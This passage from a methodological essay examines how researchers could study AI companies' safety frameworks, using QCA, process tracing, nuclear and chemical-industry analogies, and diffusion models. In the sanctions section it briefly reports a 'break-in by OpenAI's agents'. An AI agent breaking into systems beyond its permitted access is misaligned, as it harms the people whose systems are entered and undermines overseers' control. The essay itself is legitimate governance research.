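The figures of 75% to 100% probably overstate the danger for a careful researcher, because Krogslund and colleagues drew the consistency thresholds at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, including values that nobody would defend. Their results on small changes are stronger evidence of the danger. In the study of trade reform, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.77 added weak economic growth to the combination that was supposed to produce rapid reform, and a researcher could not use knowledge of Latin America to decide which of those two thresholds is right.

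### Errors, and the double bind

QCA can also be sensitive to errors in the data. In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Hug considers the method perfectly justifiable for testing claims that allow no exceptions on data that contain no errors, but doubts that many fields meet both conditions.

Our example has 27 codes, because each of the nine companies is coded on two conditions and one outcome. We can test the effect of a single coding error by changing each code in turn and repeating the analysis. With a consistency threshold of 0.85, 14 of the 27 possible errors change at least one of the two solutions, and seven of those leave no solution at all. For example, if Meta's document did not count as a full framework, only four of the five American signatories would have published. Consistency would fall to 0.80, so no combination would pass. With a threshold of 0.80, only seven of the 27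 errors change a solution.

Adding more companies might help, since QCA often needs a large data set to recover even a simple causal model. But errors are harder to keep out of a larger data set, and QCA can be highly sensitive to them. Arel-Bundock used simulations to show this trade-off in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*.

AI companies illustrate both sides of this. METR's index covers all twenty Seoul signatories, and adding DeepSeek and Alibaba makes 22 companies:

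| Signed in Seoul | American parent | Published a framework | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 9 of 11 | 0.82 |
| Yes | No | 3 of 9 | 0.33 |
| No | Yes | No companies | Unknown |
| No | No | 0 of 2 | 0 |

The association with nationality is weaker but still unlikely to be due to chance. If the twelve frameworks were distributed at random, American companies would get nine or more of them only 1.5% of the time. Yet "signed and American" now meets a threshold of 0.80 but not one of 0.85.

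The two exceptions are IBM and Inflection, and both are hard to code. A lenient coder might accept IBM's summary of its practices as a framework, or leave out Inflection as no longer a frontier developer. Either decision raises consistency to at least 0.90. Adding thirteen companies made the sample more representative, but the result now depends on how we classify these two cases. Like the smaller sample, the larger one includes no American company that declined to sign.

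### What QCA's defenders answer

Lucas and Szatrowski (2014) made the harshest criticism in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective*. They tested QCA on simulated data whose true causes they knew, and concluded that it was "a nonanalytic means to identify asymmetric causal illusions". Gibson and Vann report that Ragin and another sociologist, Stephen Vaisey, separately failed to replicate the problems that Lucas and Szatrowski had found under ideal conditions. Rohlfing also notes a "notorious mistake" in their first simulation. Their study alone isn't a good reason to reject QCA, but the study's flaws don't affect the results of Braumoeller or of Krogslund and colleagues.

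In the blog post *Surprised, anyone?* (2015), Rohlfing replied to the critics that measurement error threatens every method and that a QCA solution unsurprisingly depends on which cases the researcher includes. This is fair, but the size of the effect also matters. One wrong code rarely changes the result of a regression on a thousand cases, while about half of the possible single coding errors would change our QCA result. Rohlfing's defence is a better reason not to single out QCA than to trust a study of nine companies.

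Michael Baumgartner and Alrik Thiem argued in *Often Trusted but Never (Properly) Tested* that earlier simulations, including those of Lucas and Szatrowski, had tested QCA incorrectly. Baumgartner and Thiem generated data from known causal structures and checked whether everything in each solution was true of the structure behind it. By this standard, only the parsimonious solution was correct, so they recommended that researchers looking for causes stop using the conservative and intermediate ones.

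The June 2026 table illustrates their argument. Every American company in it had signed, so the table could not show that signing made a difference to American companies. The conservative solution includes signing anyway, just as it would include the coin if it had come up heads for all five. On this view, leaving signing out means only that the data contain no evidence that it mattered, not that it was irrelevant. Others object that a parsimonious solution can depend on implausible assumptions about missing cases. The 2023 data give this objection some support, because most of the American companies we added that had not signed had no framework.

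Ioana-Elena Oana and Carsten Schneider offered a more practical answer in *A Robustness Test Protocol for Applied QCA* (2021). The researcher varies the calibration anchors, the consistency threshold and the minimum number of cases, and reports how far each can move before the solution changes. The researcher then compares the original solution with plausible alternatives to find the robust core they all share, and identifies the cases that only some of them explain. Krogslund and colleagues had similarly asked researchers to show readers the results for many settings before defending their preferred settings.

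Every combination has a consistency of either 0 or 1, so any consistency threshold above 0 gives the same two solutions for the nine companies. Both solutions also stay the same if we require at least two cases for each combination. If we require three, we lose all four companies without a framework, and the parsimonious solution becomes the absurd claim that any company would publish one.

This protocol would catch the problem found in the trade study, where a small change in a threshold altered the solution. It would not show whether "American" is a proxy for some other condition, or that the institute's selection left out Naver, G42 and Cohere. These three are good cases to study next because they published frameworks without having an American parent. If drafts or interviews showed that all three started work on their frameworks because of the summit, signing would look more important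 than it does among the nine. Researchers would then have to find out why the same promise didn't have that effect on Mistral and Z.ai.

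## How these methods have been used on technology governance

Researchers have already used QCA to study AI policy, but their cases were governments rather than companies. *Destined for Balance?* (Sun and Chen, 2025) examines why some countries concentrate power over AI in the central government while others share it with local governments, companies and researchers. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, examines which US states introduce the most AI bills. *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) examines how Chinese provinces responded to the national AI plan of 2017.

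Researchers have used process tracing and paired comparison for longer, to study nuclear weapons and industries that promised to control their own dangers. These studies are more relevant to why a company keeps or drops a promise.

### Governments' AI policies

| Study | Cases | Conditions | Consistency | Coverage | Robustness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Chen | 8 countries | Income, AI research capacity, ethical risk | 0.86 for each of two outcomes | 0.77 (decentralised) and 0.86 (centralised) | Yes, and one result changed |
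| Denford and colleagues | 50 US states, with 385 bills | Age of population, income, poverty, governor's party, voters' party | None given | Broad bands only | None given |
| Khanal and colleagues | 30 Chinese provinces | Private-sector strength, academic strength, income, political power | 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the path | None given for the solutions | None given |

Sun and Chen compared eight countries and found that those with strong AI research govern AI in a more decentralised way than those with weak research. They describe the path to decentralised governance as high income combined with strong research. But each country belongs to the high-income set at least as fully as to the strong-research set, so the combination has the same scores as research alone. They also call high income necessary for decentralised governance, with a consistency of 0.96. But seven of the eight countries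 count as high-income, so the consistency for centralised governance is nearly as high, at 0.85.

The study's main weakness is that its outcome, decentralisation, overlaps with its most important condition, research capacity. Sun and Chen measure decentralisation partly by a country's open AI models, datasets and developer communities. They measure research capacity by the country's articles, patents, AI systems, supercomputers and private investment. A country with a large AI industry will tend to score high on both, however its government works.

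Their measure also ranks China as the most decentralised of the eight, at 0.97 against 0.88 for the United States, probably in part because they count local AI policies as a sign of local power. Khanal and colleagues interpret the same kind of document as a response to a central mandate. They count a province as having taken up the national plan if it issued a long-term plan that cites the national one.

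Both readings have some support. The national plan mentions national security eight times, while the provincial documents mention it four times in total. The provinces mostly wanted economic growth, and their 2020 targets for the core AI industry added up to 432 billion yuan, nearly three times the national target. Governments can publish similar plans for different reasons, and so can companies. A researcher who treated all eleven frameworks that followed Anthropic's as imitation would miss any that a company wrote to satisfy a government.

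Both studies also score cases relative to one another. Sun and Chen's anchors for full membership, crossover and full non-membership match the 95th, 50th and 5th percentiles of the eight countries' scores, so half the countries must count as decentralised, however centralised they are. Khanal and colleagues scored most of their variables by rank. If we scored safety frameworks this way, Anthropic's would count as fully strict, although Stelling and colleagues gave it only 34%.

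With so few countries, the pattern could also be luck. If we split them at the crossover, three of the four countries with strong research are decentralised, and chance alone would produce three or more about one time in four.

### Which of these results survive a different threshold

Sun and Chen tested robustness by raising the consistency threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. The path to decentralised governance then included a third condition, high ethical risk, and only the United States and China still clearly belonged to it. Sun and Chen therefore say that their original path is not robust. The path changed because Germany and Singapore have the same combination of conditions but different outcomes, with Germany scoring 0.69 for decentralisation and Singapore 0.18. Recalculating from the published scores gives this combination a consistency of 0.82, so it passes the lower threshold but not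 the higher one.

Khanal and colleagues report no such test, but they published their truth tables, so we can run one. One of their outcomes is breadth, which is how many of five kinds of policy instrument, such as financial incentives or training, a province used. They found two paths to high breadth. Both include high income and political power, but one also requires a weak academic sector and the other a weak private sector. It would be strange if weakness in either sector helped, and six provinces that are strong on all four conditions, including Beijing and Shanghai, fell just below the consistency cutoff, at 0.84.

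At a threshold of 0.80, the solution also includes those six provinces, Hubei and Tianjin. The two paths become a strong academic sector with high income, and a strong private sector with high income and political power. Neither path now requires weakness in any area, so the supposed benefit of weakness came from the choice of threshold.

The one path they found to fast adoption covers four provinces, but two of these, Guangdong and Anhui, were only the 13th and 18th fastest of the 24 that adopted a plan. The path does not cover the two fastest provinces, Guizhou and Jiangxi, which took 70 and 81 days.

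Denford and colleagues, who published the least detail, found the most AI bills in Democratic-leaning states with younger populations and in richer states with Democratic governors. Five conditions allow 242 possible claims about sufficiency, and the study had eight outcomes, so some claims would fit well by chance. The researchers published no consistency scores or truth table, so readers cannot tell how well the reported claims fit the data.

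The definitions are also unclear. Denford and colleagues define low activity as the absence of AI legislation, although every state had at least one AI bill. They also list Virginia as having a Republican governor when explaining transparency bills, but a Democratic one when explaining governance bills. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but readers cannot check without the data.

### What a study of companies could borrow

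The exceptions in the Chinese study may be its most useful part. Guangxi is weak on all four conditions, yet it used all five kinds of instrument and issued 20 policies. Khanal and colleagues credit regional leaders who hoped to use AI to build ties with Southeast Asia. Beijing is strong on all four but took almost six years to adopt a plan. Khanal and colleagues suggest that its party secretary was so close to Xi Jinping that he didn't need to prove his loyalty. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. Each needs a test on other cases, as would any explanation of why Magic published a safety framework and Mistral did not.

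Speed of compliance would be a good outcome to borrow for studying AI companies. Sixteen companies accepted the Seoul commitments on the same day and with the same deadline, so a researcher could count the days each took to publish a safety framework. Companies that had published one before the summit would need a separate analysis.

Denford and colleagues distinguish governments that cannot act, because they lack money or staff, from governments that do not want to. This distinction is also useful for studying AI companies, because a code of 0 for "no framework" in a case like Mistral's does not show whether the company was unable or unwilling to adopt one.

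Data on AI companies would be harder to get than data on US states, which all have public figures for income, age and voting. The corresponding facts about companies, such as the size of a safety team or the expected cost of a pause, are mostly private.

### Norm or interest: the non-use of nuclear weapons

When a company refrains from releasing a dangerous model, it can be hard to tell whether it did so because of its promise or because the release was not worth it. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, faced the same difficulty in asking why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. The usual answer is fear of retaliation, so Tannenwald chose four wars in which American leaders did not have to fear it: against Japan in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam, and in the Persian Gulf in 1991.

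This choice of cases ruled out the main rival explanation, but other material reasons remained possible. The United States might have had too few bombs or no good targets, or it might have feared a wider war. If such reasons were enough, Tannenwald argued, records of the decisions should show officials weighing military benefits against drawbacks. If a taboo also mattered, officials should refer to it, either by worrying about the harm other people's disapproval would do or by saying that using the weapons was simply wrong.

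The records from 1945 contain little sign that officials hesitated to use the atomic bomb. The secretary of war later wrote that it had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive. By the Korean War, officials were hesitating, but at first they also had material reasons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in 1950 that the stockpile was too small and that Korea offered few useful targets.

Evidence from later in the Korean War makes it easier to tell the explanations apart. The US nuclear stockpile grew from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187 in 1953, so scarcity no longer explained restraint. President Eisenhower thought one area of Korea offered a good target. Yet in March 1953 he told his National Security Council that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". Both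 men were speaking in private and disliked the constraint, so they had little reason to invent it.

An episode from the Vietnam War resembles an experiment. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, described several hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion would drive metal projectiles at the enemy, so the target would suffer only conventional effects. In another, the nuclear explosion would happen inside the United States. The planners rejected all of them. If they had objected only to the damage on the battlefield, these designs should have met the objection. However, we have only Cohen's recollection, and the planners may also have feared setting a precedent for other countries, which is a material reason.

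Tannenwald's test is easier for the taboo explanation to pass than for its rival. The rival explanation is that material factors fully account for the non-use of nuclear weapons, so good evidence that a norm mattered at all counts against it. Tannenwald does not claim that the taboo explains most of the restraint. That restraint might not have held in Korea. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a contingency plan that included atomic attacks on China, and China agreed to acceptable peace terms a few weeks later. Tannenwald also acknowledged in a later article that theories of self-interest could easily explain a taboo, because a convention against such destructive weapons is in everyone's interest.

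For AI companies, the best evidence would likewise come from people who resented a promise but admitted that it constrained them. Karnofsky's account of the pressure that Anthropic's old policy created is one example, although he published it while defending the change. As a counterpart to Cohen's designs, researchers could also look for a case in which breaking a pledge would have been harmless and profitable, but staff still objected because the company had promised. That would suggest that the promise itself mattered.

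A study of AI companies would have much more trouble finding comparable archives. Tannenwald could read minutes of National Security Council meetings, parts of which stayed secret until 1996, but companies have no general duty to open their board papers, even after forty years. The nuclear taboo also had decades to take hold, whereas Anthropic's pause pledge lasted less than two and a half years.

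### Science or profit: DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, made something close to an if-then commitment in 1975. It said it would stop making the chemicals, which were used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". Two chemists had argued the year before that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

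DuPont said it had followed the science, and the events of 1988 fit this account. An international panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. The scientist and a colleague recommended that the company cut back production, and senior management agreed within a week. An official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week.

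*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) argues that the important decision came earlier, in September 1986, when DuPont first supported international limits on CFCs. Scientists were still debating what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica, and aircraft measurements gave strong evidence that chlorine compounds were responsible only a year later. Settled science therefore cannot explain the 1986 decision.

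Profit can better explain DuPont's support for a limit on CFCs. The two main CFCs had earned the company little since the late 1970s. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would not pay that while the old chemicals were available. A limit would create a market for the substitutes. In its position statement, DuPont (1986) complained that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives needed to bring alternatives into use.

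Management had already worked out the commercial case in 1986, so we would expect nobody to discuss money in 1988 even if profit drove the decision. We would expect the same if science drove it. The testimony that nobody discussed money therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is of little help in deciding between the two explanations.

Science still had some influence on DuPont in 1986. That June, two of its specialists modelled rising CFC production and concluded that it would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tried. Management accepted their advice to hold production at existing levels. The forecast may have been enough to persuade the company, although the cause of the ozone hole was not yet clear.

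European producers resisted limits on CFCs for longer than DuPont did, although they could read the same published science and, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, had the same long-term economic interest in substitutes. One important difference was that DuPont expected strict regulation in the United States, where the government had already banned most CFC aerosols. But DuPont's managers also worked unusually closely with officials and outside groups, so the comparison does not show how much the threat of regulation mattered by itself.

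The study's main weakness is its heavy reliance on what DuPont officials told the researchers. For example, Maxwell and Briscoe rule out expiring patents as a motive because the officials reported no such influence. They also cite no internal profit forecast from before September 1986, which would be the best evidence that managers were considering profit. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". The remark fits the profit explanation but is weak evidence of what DuPont's leaders were thinking two decades earlier.

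The profits were probably smaller than DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's substitutes, and Congress taxed the windfall from scarcer CFCs. This doesn't count against the profit explanation, which depends on what managers expected when they decided.

Two lessons carry over to AI companies. Researchers should look for the decision that made a later announcement easy, which for Anthropic may have come months before February 2026. They should also ask what else the company had to sell. OpenAI had another flagship when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, much as DuPont had substitutes for CFCs, but a company that paused all training of frontier models would have no obvious product to replace them. DuPont kept its promise once doing so looked profitable, so we cannot infer from its case whether a company would keep a promise at great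 cost.

### Sanctions and shared liability: chemicals and nuclear power

In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes for its members, to regain public trust after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used US government data on toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies. They found that members reduced their pollution no faster and, if anything, more slowly. The programme had no explicit penalties for ignoring the codes, so a company could join for its reputation and change little.

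Joseph Rees described a more successful case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear plant operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, grade each plant, and the chief executives learn how their plants compare.

The institute could also pressure a company that ignored it. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sharply criticised the owner's senior managers to the company's board, and its top executives soon left. This is evidence about the mechanism because it shows how an industry body with no power to close a plant could still hurt a company's executives.

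The contrast suggests that self-regulation works better when members face sanctions and when one company's accident would hurt them all. Under the Price-Anderson Act, for example, if damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the reactor owner's private insurance, the operators of other reactors have to contribute.

A comparison of two industries cannot prove this. Besides sanctions and shared liability, nuclear operators differed from chemical companies in three ways. A federal regulator could close their plants, they were few and ran similar equipment, and most had regional monopolies, so they did not compete for customers. Any of these five differences, or any combination of them, could explain the contrast. Chemical companies also shared some of the consequences of an accident, because Bhopal damaged the whole industry's reputation. This points slightly towards sanctions as the more important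 factor, although shared damage to a reputation ties companies together much less closely than shared liability does.

The evidence also differs in quality. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members, but Rees could not, because every American nuclear operator joined the institute. The federal regulator was also tightening its own rules over the same years, which makes the institute's effect harder to isolate. A better test would follow one industry as its sanctions changed. For example, the chemical association later required members to get outside certification, so researchers could compare members' pollution before and after the requirement.

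Frontier AI companies resemble the chemical industry more than the nuclear industry on sanctions. They have no formal way to penalise a rival that weakens its safety framework, and they compete hard for customers. They share some of the consequences of one another's accidents. Amodei, for example, cited the break-in by OpenAI's agents when he called for slower development across the industry. But an AI company may also gain customers when a rival has an accident, unlike a nuclear utility with a regional monopoly.

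King and Lenox's design would be hard to repeat for AI because no public register shows how dangerous each company's models are, the way the toxic-release data show pollution. Incident reports under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act may eventually help, although a careful company could report more incidents simply because it looks for them.

### Rating the companies' voluntary commitments

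*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) comes closest to studying the safety commitments themselves. It is a structured comparison of AI companies' voluntary commitments with five other arrangements: rules for sentencing algorithms in American courts, US regulation of AI medical devices, the EU's AI Act, international nuclear inspections, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

Rost rated each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six questions drawn from political theory, including whether the people affected can contest decisions and whether an outside body can correct or halt an AI system. Only five of the 36 ratings were "failing", and the voluntary commitments received four of them, for legitimacy, accountability, people's ability to contest decisions, and resilience if part of the system breaks down. They were rated "strained" on the other two questions.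 Rost's main criticism is that the companies write the standards, run the tests and interpret the results, so publishing more information would not create an independent overseer.

Rost devised the six-part framework and assigned all the ratings alone, and at least two of the ratings for voluntary commitments are debatable. Rost rated the commitments "strained" on correction because companies can correct their own systems, although the question is about external mechanisms. Rost rated the UK institute "failing" on the same question because it cannot compel companies to do anything, and concedes that another reviewer could rate the voluntary commitments "failing" too. On accountability, Rost states that no institution can impose consequences on the companies. But SB 53 now binds large developers to their published frameworks, so another reviewer might have given a slightly better rating.

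Rost also asked whether governance weakens as AI systems become more capable than their overseers. If we leave out nuclear inspections and order the other five cases by this gap in capability, the number of strained or failing ratings runs 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6. Without the voluntary commitments it runs 3, 1, 3 and 4, which shows little sign of a trend. The companies combine the most capable systems with the weakest institutions, so the sample cannot show which of the two is responsible for their higher count. Rost acknowledges this and presents the pattern as a hypothesis for other coders to test.

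The US medical-device regulator lets a manufacturer specify in advance how it may change an AI device, and reviews any change outside that plan. Rost suggests that AI companies could likewise set their danger thresholds and tests in advance, with a regulator reviewing any departure. Existing safety frameworks specify thresholds and tests, but the company decides when to change them.

None of these studies treats individual AI companies as its cases. Rost groups all their commitments into one case, so the ratings cannot explain why Meta published a framework and Mistral did not, or why Anthropic rewrote its pause pledge. A researcher could ask the same six questions of each company, but some answers would be nearly identical, since no company's framework has a democratic mandate. Asking who can approve or block a revision would probably show more differences between companies. At least two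 people should score the answers independently before comparing them with what each company later did.

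## What so few and so closely connected companies can show

Independent scoring would reduce errors in the data, but there would still be few companies to study. Twelve have published a safety framework, and perhaps ten others could have. Many of the twelve share advisers and former colleagues and had the same deadline.

### Matches that arise by chance

Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index have a framework. Suppose a researcher tries out a condition that has nothing to do with safety but happens to be present in five of the nine. As with nationality, the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 126, because there are 126 ways to choose five companies from nine. If the researcher tries thirty such conditions, each independent of the others, the chance of at least one perfect match is

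$$1-\left(\frac{125}{126}\right)^{30}\approx 0.21$$

With 87 conditions, the chance would be about one half. A researcher could realistically try thirty, since the institute alone collects evidence on 37 indicators, and each company's age, size and ownership would be easy to add.

Researchers also tend to allow exceptions. If we accept a condition even if it misses one company with a framework and wrongly includes one without, 21 of the 126 arrangements pass, or one in six. We would then expect about five of thirty irrelevant conditions to pass.

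Real conditions overlap, so thirty of them amount to fewer than thirty separate tries, and 21% is somewhat too high. But overlap also means that when one condition matches by chance, others tend to match too. A researcher who finds that nationality, a closed flagship model and some third trait all fit may think that three findings agree, but they are really one finding, because all three traits pick out the same five companies.

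A shuffling test like Braumoeller's can account for all this if it repeats the whole search. The researcher reassigns the five frameworks in each of the 126 possible ways, tries every condition each time, and counts how often something fits as well as the best fit in the real data. The test works only if the researcher reports every condition tried. Choosing the conditions before seeing the outcome would help, but everyone who studies these companies already knows which ones have frameworks.

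Adding companies helps more. If twelve of 22 companies have frameworks, there are 646,646 possible arrangements, and the chance that even one of thirty irrelevant conditions would match perfectly is only about 1 in 20,000. That would nearly rule out chance as an explanation if each company had decided separately.

### One adviser, many frameworks

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton raised this difficulty in the 1880s, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs across about 350 societies. Galton asked how many had developed their customs independently and how many had copied them from a common source. Cases that influence one another, or share an outside influence, do not count as separate tests. Researchers call this case dependence, or Galton's problem.

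Much of the resemblance between safety frameworks comes from METR. METR says it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. It advised Anthropic on the first one, and Anthropic credited METR with a framework that "inspired our approach". G42 credits METR and SaferAI with helping to build its framework. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* gives smaller developers a template with placeholders to fill in.

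METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. It gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which receives framework updates under the EU code, and it compiles the index that researchers use to decide which companies count as adopters.

People also move between the companies. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several other researchers left OpenAI in 2020, the year before Anthropic was founded (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, a safety specialist at Anthropic, as its head of preparedness (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). Karnofsky helped METR develop the original idea before he rewrote Anthropic's version of it.

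The frameworks also appeared close together in time. More than half came out in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul was in February of that year.

If we treat the twelve companies as one group whose decisions resemble each other to a degree $\rho$, the formula for grouped observations gives the number of independent decisions they are worth:

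$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{12}{1+11\rho}$$

Nobody has measured $\rho$. At 0.2 the twelve would be worth fewer than four independent decisions, and at 0.5 fewer than two.

*Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments* (Berk and Freedman 2001) gives a good reason not to ignore dependence between cases just because a test finds none. In its example, a probation officer has a 50% chance of citing an offender for a violation if the previous case led to a citation, and a 10% chance if it did not. In a sample of 100 cases with 17 citations, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.038, but the true figure is 0.058. The 100 cases carry about as much information as 43 independent ones.

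In a second version, the officer uses whichever of the last four cases seems most similar as a guide. The true standard error is even larger, at 0.062, but the correlation between consecutive cases is only about 0.12. A researcher would probably miss a correlation that small among 100 cases and could not detect it among twelve companies.

The companies' dependence on one another matters more for some questions than for others. The twelve frameworks are close to a single test of whether AI companies invent such policies unprompted. They provide more evidence about whether a company publishes one after promising to. Twenty companies made the same promise in Seoul and eight did not keep it, so the shared text evidently did not determine what each company did.

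All twelve frameworks include accountability arrangements, but these were requested in the Seoul text, so their presence is weak evidence of any company's own thinking. The differences between the frameworks are more informative. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing solely on catastrophes.

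### Studying the copying itself

Researchers can also treat diffusion, the spread of a policy from one organisation to another, as a cause to investigate. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", and credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within a few months. But a company is likely to overrate its own influence, and Google DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's policy and only days before the Seoul summit, which may also have prompted it.

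One way to test the claim is to model each company's chance $h_i(t)$ of publishing a framework in month $t$, given that it has not already done so:

$$\operatorname{logit} h_i(t)=\alpha+\beta S_i(t)+\gamma\sum_j w_{ij}A_j(t-1)$$

Here $S_i$ indicates whether company $i$ has signed the Seoul commitments, $A_j$ indicates whether company $j$ has already published a framework, and $w_{ij}$ measures how closely the two are linked, for example by a shared adviser or by staff who moved between them. If $\gamma$ is positive, frameworks spread along those links.

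Twelve adoptions are too few to estimate this well. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events for each coefficient, so twelve are enough to estimate only one. The Seoul deadline also made many companies publish at about the same time, which could easily appear as copying in the model's estimates.

Individual provisions are more promising, because there are hundreds of them and they spread at different times. Anthropic widened its exception for competitors in October 2024. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that in 2025 both Meta and OpenAI defined acceptable risk partly by what competitors had released. This order is consistent with copying. But three companies under the same competitive pressure might each have thought of such a clause independently, so a researcher would want to see the drafts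 or find unusual wording that the clauses share.

Studies of governments suggest how to distinguish different kinds of copying. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden examined how smoking restrictions spread among the 675 largest American cities. They separated learning from earlier adopters, economic competition, imitation of larger cities and coercion by state governments, and found that the effect of imitation faded sooner than the others. Imitation and learning among AI companies can likewise be distinguished by when a provision spreads and whether it had worked. A company that imitates will adopt a prominent rival's new clause within months, whatever its results, while one that learns will wait for results and leave out clauses that failed.

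### What is uncertain when every company is in the table

Researchers who have data on all twenty Seoul signatories often still report margins of error, which seems odd when there are no other signatories to sample. In *Statistical Inference for Apparent Populations* (1995), Berk, Bruce Western and Robert Weiss named such datasets "apparent populations". An apparent population contains all the data that anyone could collect, even in principle.

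Whether a result is uncertain then depends on the researcher's question. Of the twenty signatories, 80% of those that had also signed the White House commitments published a framework, compared with 40% of the rest. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, would call this 40-point gap a descriptive quantity. When we observe every signatory, we know the gap exactly and its standard error is zero. The *effect* of signing the White House commitments remains uncertain because it depends on what each company would have done otherwise, which more data can't reveal.

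We can work out how uncertain it is by filling in the missing outcomes with the most extreme possibilities, an approach that *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) develops. Ten companies signed at the White House, and we do not know how many of them would have published without signing. Ten did not sign, and we do not know how many would have published if they had. Let $a$ be the number of non-signatories that would have published after signing, and $b$ the number of signatories that would have published anyway. The average effect across all twenty is

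$$\frac{8+a}{20}-\frac{4+b}{20}$$

Both $a$ and $b$ can be anything from 0 to 10, so the effect could lie anywhere between −30 and +70 percentage points. To narrow the range, we have to assume something about how alike the two groups were. Suppose that if both groups had signed, or neither had, the share of companies publishing would have differed between them by at most $k$ points. The effect then lies between $40-k$ and $40+k$, so signing helped on average if $k$ is below 40. A 40-point difference between the groups isn't absurd, given whom the White House invited.

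Some researchers would drop statistical inference once they have data on every case. In *Bayesian Inference for Comparative Research*, Western and Jackman (1994) respond that this commits those researchers to the strong claim that history, replayed from the same starting conditions, would produce exactly the same data. That is hard to believe of AI companies, because some of their decisions have been close.

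The usual alternative is to treat the real history as one random draw from all the histories that could have happened. Zhu takes roughly this view, treating the framework texts as a complete census and the intervals as describing the process that produced the revisions. Berk and Freedman harshly criticize this kind of reasoning in general, writing that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". By their standard, Zhu would need to show that the process behaves like random sampling, which is unlikely when companies revise in response to one another.

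Western and Jackman recommend treating probability as a measure of the researcher's own uncertainty and combining the data with what case studies have already established. Process tracing with likelihood ratios uses the same reasoning, which suits companies with detailed histories but little quantitative data. When the data are weak, the conclusions depend heavily on prior beliefs, so this approach also needs sensitivity analysis.

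They also warn that following countries over more years often adds little, because institutions change slowly. AI companies are an exception. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy in under three years.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) takes a more practical approach and asks about variation over time and cases still to come. Most people who study these twelve companies want to know what the companies will do next, or what a thirteenth would do. The companies' next revisions will be real events, so uncertainty about them doesn't depend on an imaginary population.

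### Getting at private decisions

Homewood and colleagues point out that some people inside AI companies, like outsiders, lack information about the companies' decisions. Directors, senior managers and staff on other teams may not know whether the company is following its framework, so a researcher who finds one employee willing to talk may learn very little.

They describe four kinds of information that an outside reviewer could examine:

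- structural, such as organisation charts and published policies
- procedural, such as internal reports
- operational, such as interviews with staff
- technical, such as monitoring systems and code

Most outsiders see only the first kind, while process tracing depends mainly on the second and third. By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning reviews of whether they comply with their frameworks. Such a review could settle some disputes about non-compliance, but employees may censor themselves, and a company could disclose only that the review took place.

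METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows both the extent and the limits of voluntary access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but they could redact or anonymise what they had shared. Any company could also withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. METR says that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite the comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety that a comparative researcher needs.

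Lawsuits can force companies to disclose documents they would not volunteer, as Musk's did with OpenAI's early emails. They also make a failure to find evidence more informative. If an outsider looks for a revealing message and finds none, that is almost no evidence against an explanation. But suppose an explanation has a 50% chance of being true, and that a revealing message has a 50% chance of existing if it is true and no chance if it is false. If a court-ordered search that would uncover 80% of such messages finds none, the probability of the explanation falls to 38%. Evidence from lawsuits is still biased, because the legal claim determines which documents the parties look for, each side quotes the ones that help it, and a settlement may keep the rest sealed.

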